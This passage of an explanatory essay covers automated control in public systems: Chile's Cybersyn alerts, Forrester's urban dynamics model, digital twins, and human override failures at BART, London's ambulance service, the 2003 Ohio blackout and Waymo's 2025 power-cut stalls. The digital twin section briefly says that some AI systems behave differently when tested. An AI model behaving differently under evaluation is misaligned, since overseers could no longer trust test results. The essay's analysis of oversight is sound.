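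The network worked during the strike because it avoided the problems that made Cyberstride fail. Nobody had to wait for the mainframe, and managers had a reason to report shortages because they might get a delivery. But the strike did not test the statistical software or the operations room. Shalizi says neither played a part, and he thinks telegrams would have worked as well as the network.

A political settlement ended the strike on November 2, though some popular accounts suggest that the network broke it. Allende brought senior military officers into his cabinet and made temporary concessions to conservatives. According to Medina, both the Cybersyn team and outsiders who used the network thought it had helped the government survive until the settlement. It's hard to say how much it helped, because workers also kept factories running, defended them from attack and distributed goods themselves.

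The truck owners struck again in August 1973. The network again helped officials find trucks and clear roads, but it could not stop people from attacking the trucks, buses and trains that were still running. On September 11 the armed forces overthrew Allende, and work on Cybersyn ended.

### A safeguard that depended on staff not passing on a message

Beer wanted each part of an organization to manage its own affairs unless it endangered the whole. He therefore planned for Cyberstride's alerts to go first to the affected company's interventor, who would have a set time to fix the problem. If the indicator was still abnormal after that time, the alert would go to the committee for that industry, and from there to CORFO's managers and the operations room.

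Engineers set the recovery time for each factory, a task Beer called "designing freedom". A longer recovery time gave the factory more independence but also gave a serious fault more time to spread. Beer thought the right recovery time could balance independence against this risk.

The staff didn't keep to this plan. Medina found telexes showing that when Cyberstride flagged an indicator, someone at ECOM alerted the company, CORFO's telex room and Espejo at the same time. In her earlier article, Benadof recalled that the results went to CORFO without anyone notifying the interventors. The accounts disagree about whether the factory was told, but in both, CORFO heard without waiting.

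ECOM's staff bypassed the safeguard without rewriting the software or repealing the rule. They saw each alert first, and the safeguard worked only if they withheld the alert from senior officials for the agreed number of days. Sending everyone the same message was easier than tracking how much time each factory had left. In a country short of food and fuel, keeping bad news from the government may also have seemed irresponsible.

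The design of the operations room would have weakened the safeguard too. One panel had three colored blocks for alerts, and the green one was for problems still at the level of the individual company. Officials could therefore have read about a problem while the factory still had time to solve it.

Slow data would have caused trouble even if everyone had followed the rule. Suppose a machine breaks on Monday, the computer takes three days to process data, and the factory has three days to recover. The interventor gets the alert on Thursday and repairs the machine on Friday. His time runs out on Sunday, and the alert goes to his superiors even though he solved the problem two days earlier, because the computer doesn't process Friday's figures until Monday.

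A stronger safeguard would have made it technically difficult for headquarters to see the alert early. Shalizi points out that each factory could now run its own copy of the software on a phone. That copy could wait until the recovery time had run out before alerting headquarters. But a manager who controlled the software could suppress the alert, much as Soviet managers hid spare machines. In 1972, with only one mainframe available, a more realistic protection would have been to log who received each alert and when, and to give the interventors the right to inspect the log.

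Cybersyn only sent warnings, so the British newspaper The Observer was wrong to run the headline "Chile Run by Computer" in January 1973. Still, the fear of central control behind such stories was reasonable. Medina writes that it took little imagination to see how another government could use the system for such control. By March, Beer had received invitations from Brazil and South Africa, which both had repressive governments, to build similar systems.

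Espejo also warned of the danger. In comments on a draft of one of Beer's lectures, he wrote that cybernetics "might be used for social repression" if it dealt only with control and left out power. Yet he was one of the officials who received alerts at the same time as the factories.

### Whether workers had any control

After the October strike, Beer argued that workers should control how Chile used Cybersyn. He wanted them to build the models of their own factories, because they knew the plants best. He also helped design the buttons in the operations room so that people who couldn't type could use the room. In a February 1973 lecture, he called his designs the "people's tools".

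Medina found that most workers didn't know the system existed. The engineers had instructions to build the factory models with workers' committees, but they often talked down to the workers or dealt only with management. The team prepared training courses, but these ended before they could have much effect. An engineer who modeled textile factories wrote in 1973 that he hadn't met a single manager who was really motivated by the planned revolution in management. Managers accepted his work only so far as it made their usual methods more efficient.

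Those methods could also work against the workers. Medina notes that the engineers timed tasks, a technique that employers elsewhere had used to control workers more tightly. She also doubts that Beer could have solved the problem by putting workers' representatives in charge of Cybersyn, because such representatives often grow apart from the people they speak for.

The best evidence for Beer comes from Mademsa, a maker of electrical equipment. Its interventor said the production charts motivated employees, who used the figures to argue for bonuses. He isn't a neutral witness, because he was also a director of ECOM, and Mademsa stopped work on Cybersyn when he left. But his account is a plausible example of what workers could do with production figures once they were allowed to see them.

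Espejo remembers more cooperation, writing that engineers agreed on the indicators with both managers and workers. He was writing nearly fifty years later, whereas the textile engineer described the work while it was going on. Practice may also have varied between factories.

### Espejo's defense

Espejo accepts that some criticism of Cybersyn's technology may be fair, but he argues that the project's great contribution was the *viable system model*, Beer's theory of how an organization can hold together while its parts run themselves. The lower three of the model's five levels handle daily operations, and the upper two set the general direction and step in only when the lower levels can't cope. Each part has the same structure inside it, so the model can describe a workshop, a company or a country.

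After the coup, Espejo moved to Britain, where he and his students developed a version of Cyberstride for microcomputers called Cyberfilter. He worked with companies such as 3M and Hydro Aluminium and found that his clients wanted help understanding their organizations more than they wanted the software. This suggests that managers found the model useful, although Espejo made his living by applying it. It doesn't show that the model worked in Chile, where staff bypassed the rule meant to give factories independence.

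The statistical method did better. A team in Uruguay later used it to track indicators for President Julio María Sanguinetti's office, and the results impressed Espejo. But he complained that the project had become just an information system and did nothing to balance power between the government and companies.

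## Computer models of whole cities that could not be tested

Since the late 1950s, American planners had wanted a simulator like Cybersyn's CHECO, but for cities. In *Models and Techniques for Urban Planning*, Douglass Lee compared a city model to a wind tunnel, where engineers can test a model airplane before anyone flies the real one.

Engineers trust wind tunnels because they have compared the results with real flights many times. Planners couldn't test their city models this way. If San Francisco cleared its slums, they couldn't observe what would have happened had the slums stayed, and some effects of clearing them would take decades to appear.

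### Models for Pittsburgh and San Francisco

The first working simulation of urban land use was probably Ira Lowry's 1964 model of the Pittsburgh region, which Iacono, Levinson and El-Geneidy (2008) describe in *Models of Transportation and Land Use Change*. Lowry wanted to estimate how slum clearance and urban renewal would shift homes and businesses around the region. The user enters the location of industries that sell mostly to customers outside the region. The program then places their workers' homes, adds shops and services for those residents, places the service workers' homes, and so on.

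Each area's share of a workplace's employees is proportional to *w* × e^(−*βt*), where *w* is the land available for housing, *t* is the distance to work and *β* is how strongly distance puts people off. Suppose a mill employs 1,000 people, and two areas with equal amounts of land lie 2 and 5 miles away. If *β* is 0.3, about 710 workers live in the nearer area and 290 in the farther one. If clearance doubles the housing land in the farther area, the split becomes about 550 to 450. Planners can choose *β* to match where people live today, but the formula leaves out rents. If the new homes are expensive, the mill's workers may not move there.

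San Francisco commissioned a model of its housing market as part of a federal renewal program. The data summaries alone from Arthur D. Little, the City Planning Commission's consultants, filled 393 pages (*Data abstracts, San Francisco community renewal program*, 1963). *A Simulation Model for Renewal Programming* explains how the model simulated the effects of private owners' decisions and public programs on the city's housing. The model did not include transportation.

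The model was poorly received. Brewer (1970), in *Evaluation and Innovation in Urban Research*, looked at two policy simulation projects and found salesmanship, technical and theoretical weaknesses, and participants with very different ideas of what they were doing. According to DeLeon (1973), in *Problems in Urban Modeling*, Brewer's later book criticized San Francisco's model and another for Pittsburgh on practical, technical, theoretical and ethical grounds. San Francisco's planners may have learned something from the work, but they did not get a dependable way to test renewal plans.

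Agencies that hired consultants to build their models often had trouble later. *Land-Use Modeling* (Brown, Ginn and colleagues, 1972) reports that an agency that bought a complete model probably would not understand it. The staff could use the first forecasts, but to change anything they had to rehire the consultant, build their own model or do without. Downtown business groups and politicians also sometimes pressed analysts for optimistic forecasts, which are harder to challenge when few people understand the model.

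### Forrester's imaginary city

Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, modeled a generic city rather than a particular one. His model, published in *Urban Dynamics* (1969), tracks nine *stocks*, quantities that build up or run down over time. Three are new, mature and declining businesses. Three are groups of people: managers and professionals, workers, and the "underemployed", who are unskilled or short of work. The other three are the types of housing these groups live in.

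The Harvard Crimson's *An Answer From the Computer* (1971) describes a simulated city over 250 years. The city grows for a century, until its land is full. Construction then falls sharply, but the buildings keep aging. Premium housing becomes worker housing after about 30 years, and worker housing becomes the cheapest kind after about 50, a rate of roughly 2 percent a year. The cheap housing draws underemployed people from outside until the city is no more attractive to them than anywhere else. The city ends up with many poor residents and few new businesses.

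Forrester tried four remedies over 50 simulated years, and all of them largely failed because of migration. Creating jobs attracted more people who needed jobs. A training program brought only a small gain, even though it cost nothing, always worked and reached 5 percent of the underemployed each year. Outside money for services such as schools and welfare raised the number of underemployed people per available job by 9 percent.

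In Forrester's model, low-cost housing did the most damage. It attracted migrants and took up land that businesses could have used. The newcomers raised the city's spending, which raised taxes and discouraged business further. This left more people needing cheap housing, and the cycle repeated. Forrester concluded that reviving a city required demolishing slum housing and replacing it with new businesses, according to Reason's *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"*.

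### Where the newcomers came from

This conclusion depends on who moves into the new homes and whose welfare counts. Suppose a city has 10,000 underemployed residents and 8,000 jobs they can do, so 20 percent of them have no work. The city builds homes for 1,000 people on land where a business would have created 200 jobs. If newcomers fill the homes, 3,000 out of 11,000 people have no work, or 27 percent. If the city had chosen the business, 1,800 out of 10,000 would have had no work, or 18 percent, so the housing was a mistake as measured by the city's own statistics.

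But suppose the newcomers were also unemployed where they came from, and the business opens in the next town instead. The country then has the same number of jobs and unemployed people as it would have had without the housing, and 1,000 people have homes they prefer. If the homes go to families already living in overcrowded apartments in the city, unemployment there stays at 20 percent and overcrowding falls.

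Forrester's model couldn't show these wider effects because it had no suburbs or neighboring towns. The writer Kevin Baker made this criticism in a passage quoted in a post by the software company Glitch. Forrester's group did work on the gap, and a list kept by the System Dynamics Society includes a 1971 memo on interactions between city and suburb. Much later, *Spatial urban dynamics*, by Sanders and Sanders, divided the city into areas to answer criticism of the original model.

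The suburb of Concord, Massachusetts, used Forrester's theory to limit its own growth. Alfeld (1995), in *Urban Dynamics: The First Fifty Years*, describes leading discussions in the town, where he and Forrester both lived. Simple models repeatedly led residents to conclude that limiting housing would stop growth. The town bought building lots along scenic roads and restricted its utility network. Between 1970 and 1990, the population rose only from 15,000 to 16,500, and the price of a typical three-bedroom house went from $42,500 to over $300,000.

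Alfeld writes that residents found this acceptable as a way to stop growth, particularly when it affected only newcomers. Their measure of success left the newcomers out. If Boston demolishes cheap housing and Concord builds very little, both may do well by their own measures while poor families have fewer homes they can afford.

### Reruns, and a test in Lowell

Other researchers soon ran the model with different assumptions. *A Critique of Forrester's Model of an Urban Area* (Gray, Pessel and Varaiya, 1972) tried rent control, changed important parameters and varied how much labor businesses needed. *Forrester's Urban Dynamics* (Jaeckel, 1972) varied the rates at which housing and industry changed from one type to another, to find which assumptions determined the results. *Assumptions In Forrester's Urban Dynamics Model And Their Implications* (Babcock, 1972) modified the model to fit urban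 data and found that the city settled into a different equilibrium.

These reruns mean that anyone relying on Forrester's advice needed evidence for his particular assumptions, though they don't prove that low-cost housing helps cities.

HUD, the federal housing department, paid $210,000 for a two-year attempt to get that evidence. Alfeld, who ran the urban dynamics program at MIT, recalls that the advisory committee included some of its harshest critics. They wouldn't accept any relationship in the model without published data or research behind it, so they rejected nearly everything. Forrester replied in 1973 that many of their objections came from other kinds of modeling and did not apply in the same way to his.

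Forrester had a point, because a model can help people think about a city before anyone has measured every link in it. But he was also recommending demolition, so he needed to name a result that would have shown the model was wrong. In a later recollection, reprinted in *How the Urban Decay Crisis Was Solved*, he says that audiences of city officials and Black residents needed three to five hours to understand and accept his argument about housing. Their change of mind is evidence that he could persuade people, not that he could predict what happens to a city.

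The project's practical test was in Lowell, a declining mill town with 12 percent unemployment. The team adjusted a few parameters until the model reproduced Lowell's past growth. But the only data they could compare it with were census population counts and a few newspaper stories, so nobody could check its figures for housing and jobs. Many different models could have produced the same population curve.

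Lowell's leaders used ideas from the model anyway. The school board had borrowed an empty factory as a high school and could have bought it cheaply, but gave it up to keep the site for industry. Six months later Wang, a computer company, bought the building and brought 1,000 jobs. Alfeld is sure urban dynamics helped, though he admits no one could separate its effect from other causes. A simple rule of saving industrial land for employers would have led to the same decision.

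### Lee's seven charges

Lee's "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" (1973) compared city models to dinosaurs, argued that they had achieved none of their goals, and made seven charges against them. Pelzer and te Brömmelstroet (2013), in *Van Rouwbericht naar Geboortekaartje* ("From Obituary to Birth Announcement"), checked each charge against Dutch transport planning. Their findings and the 2008 review by Iacono and colleagues suggest that computing has solved some of the problems.

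| Lee's charge | Have better computers answered it? |
|---|---|
| The models covered too much and served too many purposes | No. Modelers can add more parts, and usually do |
| The results were too coarse for most decisions | Largely. Models can follow single households, though the detail may be falsely precise |
| They needed enormous amounts of data | Partly. Data on car travel are plentiful, but those on walking and cycling are poor |
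| Their structure contained hidden, mistaken assumptions | No, although the theory behind some models has improved |
| They had too many interactions for anyone to follow | No. Larger models have more |
| Working with the computer replaced thinking about the problem | No, but planners trust the results less blindly |
| A full model cost at least $500,000 | Partly. Some software is free, but the main Dutch models cost millions to keep running |

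Britton Harris, a defender of large models, argued in the 1990s that computing advances would remove many of these problems. He also thought Lee blamed the wrong people, saying models had grown because planners asked for them to cover more. Both arguments are partly right. Newer models include land prices and changes over time, which most early ones lacked. But modelers used much of the extra computing power to build bigger models, and studies in the 2000s still found large variations in their results.

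A bigger model isn't necessarily more accurate. Alonso's *Data Quality and Predictive Models* starts from the fact that every measurement has some error. If a model multiplies five figures, each with an independent error of about 10 percent, the result has an error of about 22 percent. Adding a sixth figure of the same quality raises this to 24 percent, so the sixth figure is worth including only if leaving it out would cause a larger error than it adds.

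The hidden assumptions can also determine which projects get built. Dutch people make 26 percent of their trips by bicycle, but Pelzer and te Brömmelstroet found that the country's models still dealt mainly with cars and major roads. Large road projects score well because the models can calculate the travel time saved. Planners then give less thought to other measures that might work better. Pelzer and te Brömmelstroet recommend using at least two different models at each step and having independent researchers check how planners apply them.

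Lee went further and imagined a model with no statistical error. He argued that it would still be a black box because the user could see what went in and what came out but not why. Nobody could check whether the links inside it existed in the real world, and no politician would believe a result that went against his intuition or interests. This argument is slightly overstated, since doctors can trust a drug without knowing how it works if enough trials show that it works. A city model could earn trust the same way, but a city demolishes its slums too rarely to provide enough trials.

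### Digital twins as test beds

A *digital twin* is a computer model that stays up to date with data from a real system and that people use to test actions. *Design of policy digital twins incorporating multi-level agent based modelling* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a *model* has no live data connection, a *shadow* receives live data, and a *twin* also sends information back to change the real system. That return connection can let a computer act on the system instead of only advising people.

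Zurich has a digital twin for urban planning, and Hamburg is developing its own. *The Urban Model Platform* (2025) proposes shared public software for running models and simulations in such twins. This could make it easier to run two models of the same question and see where they disagree. The 2026 paper finds strong interest in using twins for public policy but fewer examples of success. Engineers also use simulated networks to develop software that may later control real ones, as with WaterAdmin.

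Live data can make a twin look more accurate than it is. Suppose the twin of the town's water tank assumes people use 100 cubic meters an hour, but they use 110. The tank's surface is 200 square meters, so after an hour the predicted level is wrong by 5 centimeters. A sensor reading then corrects it, so the display always looks right. But if engineers use the twin to test a new pumping schedule for tomorrow, no readings correct it, and after 24 hours it is wrong by 1.2 meters. A convincing display passes a test of "face" validity, as New York's fire simulation did. A better test is to cut off the live data and measure how far the forecast drifts from the real level.

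Even a twin that passes this test can be wrong about a new policy. Suppose the staff of a treatment plant add 20 milligrams of coagulant per liter when the river is clear and 40 when it is muddy. The treated water's cloudiness measures 0.1 on clear days and 0.3 on muddy ones. Two formulas fit these records perfectly:

Formula A: cloudiness = 0.1 + 0.01 × (dose − 20)

Formula B: cloudiness = 0.1 + 0.01 × (dose − 20) on clear days, and 1.3 − 0.05 × (dose − 20) on muddy days

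An AI operator proposes to save money by using the low dose on a muddy day. Formula A predicts cloudiness of 0.1, as low as on a clear day. Formula B predicts 1.3, more than four times the usual muddy-day level. If staff kept following the same rule, ten more years of records wouldn't show which formula is right, because they would never include a muddy day with a low dose.

Brown and colleagues described a similar problem in 1972. Many factories stood beside railroad sidings because they dated from before trucks were common. A model fitted to a single year's map would therefore put too many new factories beside sidings. They suggested *backcasting*, using the model to estimate an earlier period and comparing the result with what happened. They also wanted planners to vary the assumptions and see how much the forecast changed.

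The best records for testing a twin come from times when the usual pattern changed, such as when a water main closed for repairs or a plant tried a different dose. Engineers can withhold the outcome, have the twin predict it, and compare the two. They can then try the new policy on a small scale, with staff ready to reverse it, as Boston's engineers were with their signal changes. Water plants and traffic signals show the results of a change within hours or weeks, so engineers can test their twins in ways that were impossible for Forrester's 250-year simulation of a city.

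Using a digital twin to search for the best plan also tends to select plans whose benefits the twin overestimates. Suppose an AI operator compares 100 pumping schedules that would each really save 5 percent of the electricity, and the twin's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best-looking schedule will typically appear to save about 10 percent. Engineers can catch much of this overestimate by checking the chosen schedule on a separately built model, if that model doesn't have the same errors. They still need a trial on the real pumps, partly because some AI systems behave differently when tested.

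## Human override: trains, ambulances, power grids and driverless cars

Even thorough testing misses some faults, so cities also rely on staff to step in when a computer does something wrong. In the water tank example, staff couldn't step in because the only stop button was ninety minutes away. Moving the button into the control room would fix that, but someone there must still notice that the water is too high, be allowed to stop the pump and know how. The town also needs another way to get water once the pump is off.

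An override works only if staff notice the fault, have the authority, time and skill to act on it, and have a fallback. If each of these five conditions held 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵).

### The train that overran Fremont

San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit system, or BART, opened in September 1972 with trains that drove themselves. Its planners wanted trains to run 90 seconds apart at up to 80 miles an hour. An attendant rode each train as a backup. A 1976 study of automatic train control by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that every American system of this kind used automation only for normal running and relied on people for breakdowns and emergencies.

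On October 2, three weeks after the opening, a train ran past the platform at Fremont, the last station on its line, and hit a sandpile that BART had put there for such an emergency. Friedlander (1975), in *Fixing BART*, reports that a crystal oscillator in the automatic equipment had sent the wrong speed command.

Attendants were authorized and expected to intervene, but they had very little time to do it. During testing, trains had run through stations by mistake at 50 miles an hour. At that speed a train covers 73 feet a second, so if an attendant needs six seconds to be sure that it isn't braking, it travels about 440 feet in that time. Hickman (1994), in *A Comparable Systems Analysis of San Francisco's BART*, adds that the designers gave little thought to what the cab should display, such as speed limits, faults and whether the track ahead was occupied. An attendant who doesn't know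 the correct speed has to judge from the view outside whether the computer has made a mistake.

BART could fall back on manual control, but trains then had to stay below 25 miles an hour and much farther apart. Ten miles takes 24 minutes at 25 miles an hour, compared with seven and a half at 80, so every switch to manual control disrupted service.

Railroads traditionally use *fail-safe* equipment, which goes into a safe state when it breaks. For example, a signal that loses power might stop the train. This didn't help at Fremont because the faulty equipment kept sending commands. The National Transportation Safety Board studied the accident, and its *Safety Methodology in Rail Rapid Transit System Development* recommended that transit agencies abandon the fail-safe concept and manage safety in an organized way throughout a system's development.

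BART's builders had a chance to catch the problem earlier. A 1971 hazard study found that a train could receive a higher speed command than it should, but Hickman writes that the engineering consortium in charge didn't look into this before the accident. Around the same time, three BART engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder, worried about how contractors were developing and testing the train controls. According to the encyclopedia article *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, managers told them "don't make trouble" or ignored their reports. In November 1971 they took their concerns in confidence to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board.

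The board heard the criticisms in February 1972 and backed its managers, by ten votes to two in most accounts. The managers then identified the engineers and on March 3 told them to resign or be fired. The engineers refused, and BART dismissed them without written reasons, the Online Ethics Center reports. The crash seven months later doesn't prove that they had found the fault that caused it, since their criticisms covered the train control project more broadly. But they had the skill to judge the system and had noticed that it wasn't ready. They lacked the authority to delay the opening, and the board, which had it, was under political pressure to start service.

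### London's ambulances, October 1992

Before 1992, the person who answered a London ambulance call wrote the details on a form, and a conveyor belt carried it across the control room. An allocator for one of three divisions then chose an ambulance, and a dispatcher telephoned its station or passed the message to a radio operator. This was supposed to take no more than three minutes. A new computer system was meant to choose most ambulances itself and, in simple cases, send one within a minute.

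The South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) found that this design needed almost perfect information about where each vehicle was and what it was doing. Crews reported their status by pressing buttons on a terminal in the ambulance. Messages got lost in radio black spots or when many crews logged on at once. Crews sometimes forgot to press a button while looking after a patient, and some took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to.

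Small error rates add up quickly in such a system. If each job needs three status reports and 95 percent of reports arrive correctly, all three would be correct on only 86 percent of jobs (0.95³). With 1,500 emergency jobs a day, the computer would have the wrong status for a vehicle at some point in about 210 of them.

For months the service had managed these errors by using the computer alongside paper. Allocators worked next to radio operators, updated the vehicle records by hand and overrode the computer's choices when necessary. At 7 a.m. on October 26, managers removed the paper backup, separated the allocators from the radio operators, and began running London as one area. Staff could send only the ambulances the computer proposed. The software still had 81 known problems, two of them severe by the service's own definition.

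The system worked while there were few calls. As calls increased, the computer had correct information about fewer vehicles. It sent two ambulances to the same patient, or sent one when another was closer. It also produced *exception messages*, which flagged mismatches for staff to resolve. Unanswered messages generated more messages, and the growing list slowed the computer. Older messages scrolled off the top of the screen, and staff could easily miss them.

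Patients who were still waiting called again, which tied up the phones. At the worst point on October 26, callers waited an average of about ten minutes for an answer. Frustrated crews may have pressed their buttons in the wrong order or taken different vehicles, leaving the computer with even worse information.

Attempts to relieve one part of the system sometimes harmed another. Managers told crews to keep radio conversations to a minimum. More of the computer's messages then got through, but without those conversations nobody corrected the wrong allocations. Staff once cleared the whole queue of exception messages to speed up the computer, which probably left more patients with no ambulance on the way.

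The service carried fewer emergency patients on both days than on an average October day, although managers blamed unusually high demand. Much of the extra demand came from repeat calls. If every ten calls lead to two more, and those lead to more at the same rate, 100 original calls become 125. If every ten lead to five more, 100 become 200, even though the number of patients is the same.

The inquiry concluded that the computer had not technically failed on those days, because it largely did what its designers intended. But the design discouraged overrides. According to the inquiry, the system would work well only if staff trusted it completely, and it would perform worse if they regularly tried to second-guess it. This is dangerous in a system that needs people to correct its data.

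On the afternoon of October 27, the service went back to using the computer alongside paper, with more people answering calls. Staff took calls on the computer and printed the details, then contacted the nearest station to choose an ambulance. This worked reasonably well for a week, but shortly after 2 a.m. on November 4, the system froze. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little memory each time the computer sent out a vehicle, and the memory had now run out.

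A second server was supposed to take over, but the supplier had designed it for the paperless system and nobody had tested it with the printers. Staff checked the voice recordings to make sure they hadn't lost any calls and went back entirely to paper, telephone and radio. They still knew how to work that way, and the early hour kept the disruption small. News stories linked deaths to the October failure, but when the inquiry reported, no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death.

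As a service grows, it becomes harder to fall back on paper. The London Ambulance Service received 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day in 1992. By the time of its *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017), it received 1.6 million a year, or nearly 4,400 a day. A control room staffed for the work that automation leaves may have too few people to handle that many calls by hand.

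The inquiry recommended a computer system, but wanted it introduced in stages. Staff would first use it to take calls, then to see where vehicles were. After that, the computer would propose which ambulances to send, and allocators would treat its proposals as suggestions until they had complete confidence in them.

### The alarm that stopped in Ohio

FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, had almost two hours to deal with the problems that led to the blackout of August 14, 2003, but its control room operators were unaware of them for most of that time. The outage affected an area with about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario.

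A grid has too many switches, voltages and power flows for anyone to watch, so software compares the readings with set limits and sounds an alarm when something changes. FirstEnergy's alarm program got stuck while processing one alarm, and new information piled up behind it. FirstEnergy had no separate alarm to warn staff that the program had stopped, so the control room was as quiet as it would have been on a normal day.

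The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives the sequence in detail.

| Time | What happened | What staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:14 p.m. | The last valid alarm arrived | Investigators found no sign that anyone acted on the failure |
| 2:32 | A neighboring company called about a line that had briefly shut off | The control room had no alarm for it and dismissed the report |
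| 2:41 and 2:54 | The main alarm server failed, then its backup | Automatic pages reached the computer staff, who didn't tell the control room |
| 3:05 | The first of three major lines hit a tree and shut off | The control room didn't notice |
| 3:08 | Computer staff restarted the main server | They thought it was fixed, but the alarms were still frozen |
| 3:32 and 3:41 | The second and third lines hit trees | Calls from outside continued |
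| 3:42 | The control room told the computer staff that the alarms weren't working | Both groups now knew |
| 4:06 | The blackout began to spread | |

The people who knew about the server failures worked for the same company as the people who ran the grid. A phone call to the control room at 2:54 would have given its staff more than an hour to look for trouble. The rest of the system was still collecting valid data, so they could have checked the state of the grid on their screens. This would have been slow and tedious, particularly when the server failures made some screens take up to 59 seconds to refresh, but without a call the staff had no reason to start checking.

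The control room staff trusted the absence of alarms over the callers. By 3:42, only restarting the whole control system could fix the alarm program. The staff decided against this because the grid was already in a precarious state and they would have had even fewer tools during the restart.

An independent timer could have caught the failure within minutes. The alarm program would send the timer a signal every minute, and the timer would ring a bell if two signals in a row didn't arrive. The timer has to be separate from the alarm program, because FirstEnergy's backup server took over the stuck program and then failed too.

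MISO, the regional organization that oversaw FirstEnergy's grid, had a different problem. It used a *state estimator*, a program that combines measurements with a grid model to work out voltages and power flows throughout the grid. Another program then used the results to test whether the grid could survive the loss of one more line or power plant.

Suppose two identical lines together carry 1,000 megawatts, 500 on each. One shuts off, and the meter on the other rises to 1,000. If the model still shows both lines in service, no estimate can match both the model and the meter. Something similar happened to MISO at about 12:15 p.m., because its software didn't receive the status of one line automatically. An analyst corrected the status by hand. While he worked, he had stopped the program from running automatically every five minutes, and he forgot to turn the schedule back on before he went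 to lunch.

Colleagues discovered this at about 2:40, but by then another line had shut off and the model did not reflect the change. A staff member mistakenly said the line was in service, so an engineer spent about 20 minutes trying to get an answer from the model on that assumption. The tools were fully working again at 4:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, which set the industry's reliability standards, objects to explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and puts the responsibility on people and organizations. FirstEnergy's record supports this view, since the alarm program had failed before and the company had let trees grow into the space below its lines. Training control room staff to be more attentive would still have been a poor substitute for the missing timer.

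### Driverless cars in a power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog and some cars waited too long for a reply.

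More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a March 2026 city hearing. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. An ambulance was delayed 40 minutes, and cars were in firefighters' way at two fires, including the one at the substation. In one case, Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city.

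These cars stopped when they were unsure, as a cautious designer would want. A single stopped car is usually a nuisance, but hundreds can close a street. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote staff it has for each car, so the following figures are invented. Suppose 20 supervisors can each handle 12 requests an hour, or 240 in total. On a normal day 100 requests arrive each hour, so the supervisors are busy 42 percent of the time, which looks comfortable.

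Then the power fails and 1,000 requests arrive each hour. The backlog grows by 760 every hour. If the staff answer requests in order, a car that asks for help at the end of the first hour waits three hours and ten minutes. After two hours, 1,520 cars are waiting. Even if requests then return to 100 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 140 an hour, so the staff need almost eleven hours to catch up.

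All 20 supervisors noticed the problem, had the authority to help and knew what to do, but they didn't have time. A company that staffs for the average day gets no warning of this, because requests usually have unrelated causes, whereas a power cut triggers them all at once.

To handle the surge by hiring, the company would need 84 supervisors, who would be busy 10 percent of the time on normal days. Sorting the requests by urgency is cheaper. If 50 of the 1,000 hourly requests come from cars blocking an emergency vehicle or a major road, the 20 supervisors can answer those first and still have time for 190 others. They could also give one instruction to every car in the blacked-out area instead of answering the same question from each car.

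That last option requires staff to see the fleet as a whole. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school center on internet and society, some robotaxis were blocking others that day. Remote staff who help one car at a time may tell the car at the back of a line to move when only the one at the front can.

Waymo told the hearing that it had started sorting problems by urgency and had given its emergency hotline dispatchers more training. It is also giving the cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. Giving the cars more context should shorten the queue, but it probably also removes some human checks. Switzerland's grid company similarly removed human checks when its staff were too busy to approve the software's advice. Missy Cummings,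 a robotics researcher at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should control how companies use remote assistance (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

### Why good automation makes overrides harder

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are often badly placed to rescue an automated system. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the rest, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails. This work may be harder than running the process by hand all day.

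Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Alarms are the usual solution, but she asked who would notice when the alarm system itself stopped working. When that happened in Ohio 20 years later, nobody noticed. Making staff write down readings doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can copy numbers without thinking about them.

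Automatic control can also hide a fault. If the town's tank develops a leak of 150 cubic meters an hour, the controller still keeps the water between 3 and 5 meters, so the level looks normal. But the pump now runs 83 percent of the time, up from a third. If the leak grows beyond 200 cubic meters an hour, the tank starts to empty even with the pump running constantly. An alarm on the pump's running time would warn the staff much earlier than an alarm on the water level.

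Skills also fade without use. An experienced worker changes a process with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one tends to overshoot and correct repeatedly. After years of only watching a screen, an experienced worker may perform like an inexperienced one. Workers are also likely to have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

Even a skilled person needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge notes that staff who ran plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas an attendant at Fremont had seconds. Bainbridge thought that a process that can go wrong within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

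Her other remedies include letting staff run the process by hand for a short time each shift or practice on a simulator. She recommends that they practice general strategies as well as set responses, because a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. She says perhaps the final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their staff rarely get to intervene.

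She also warned that early automation was benefiting from people who had once done the work by hand. This is a concern for a plant like Hwaseong's, where some of today's staff may remember setting chemical doses themselves. Their replacements won't have that experience unless K-water arranges for them to practice.

### Do people catch an AI's mistakes?

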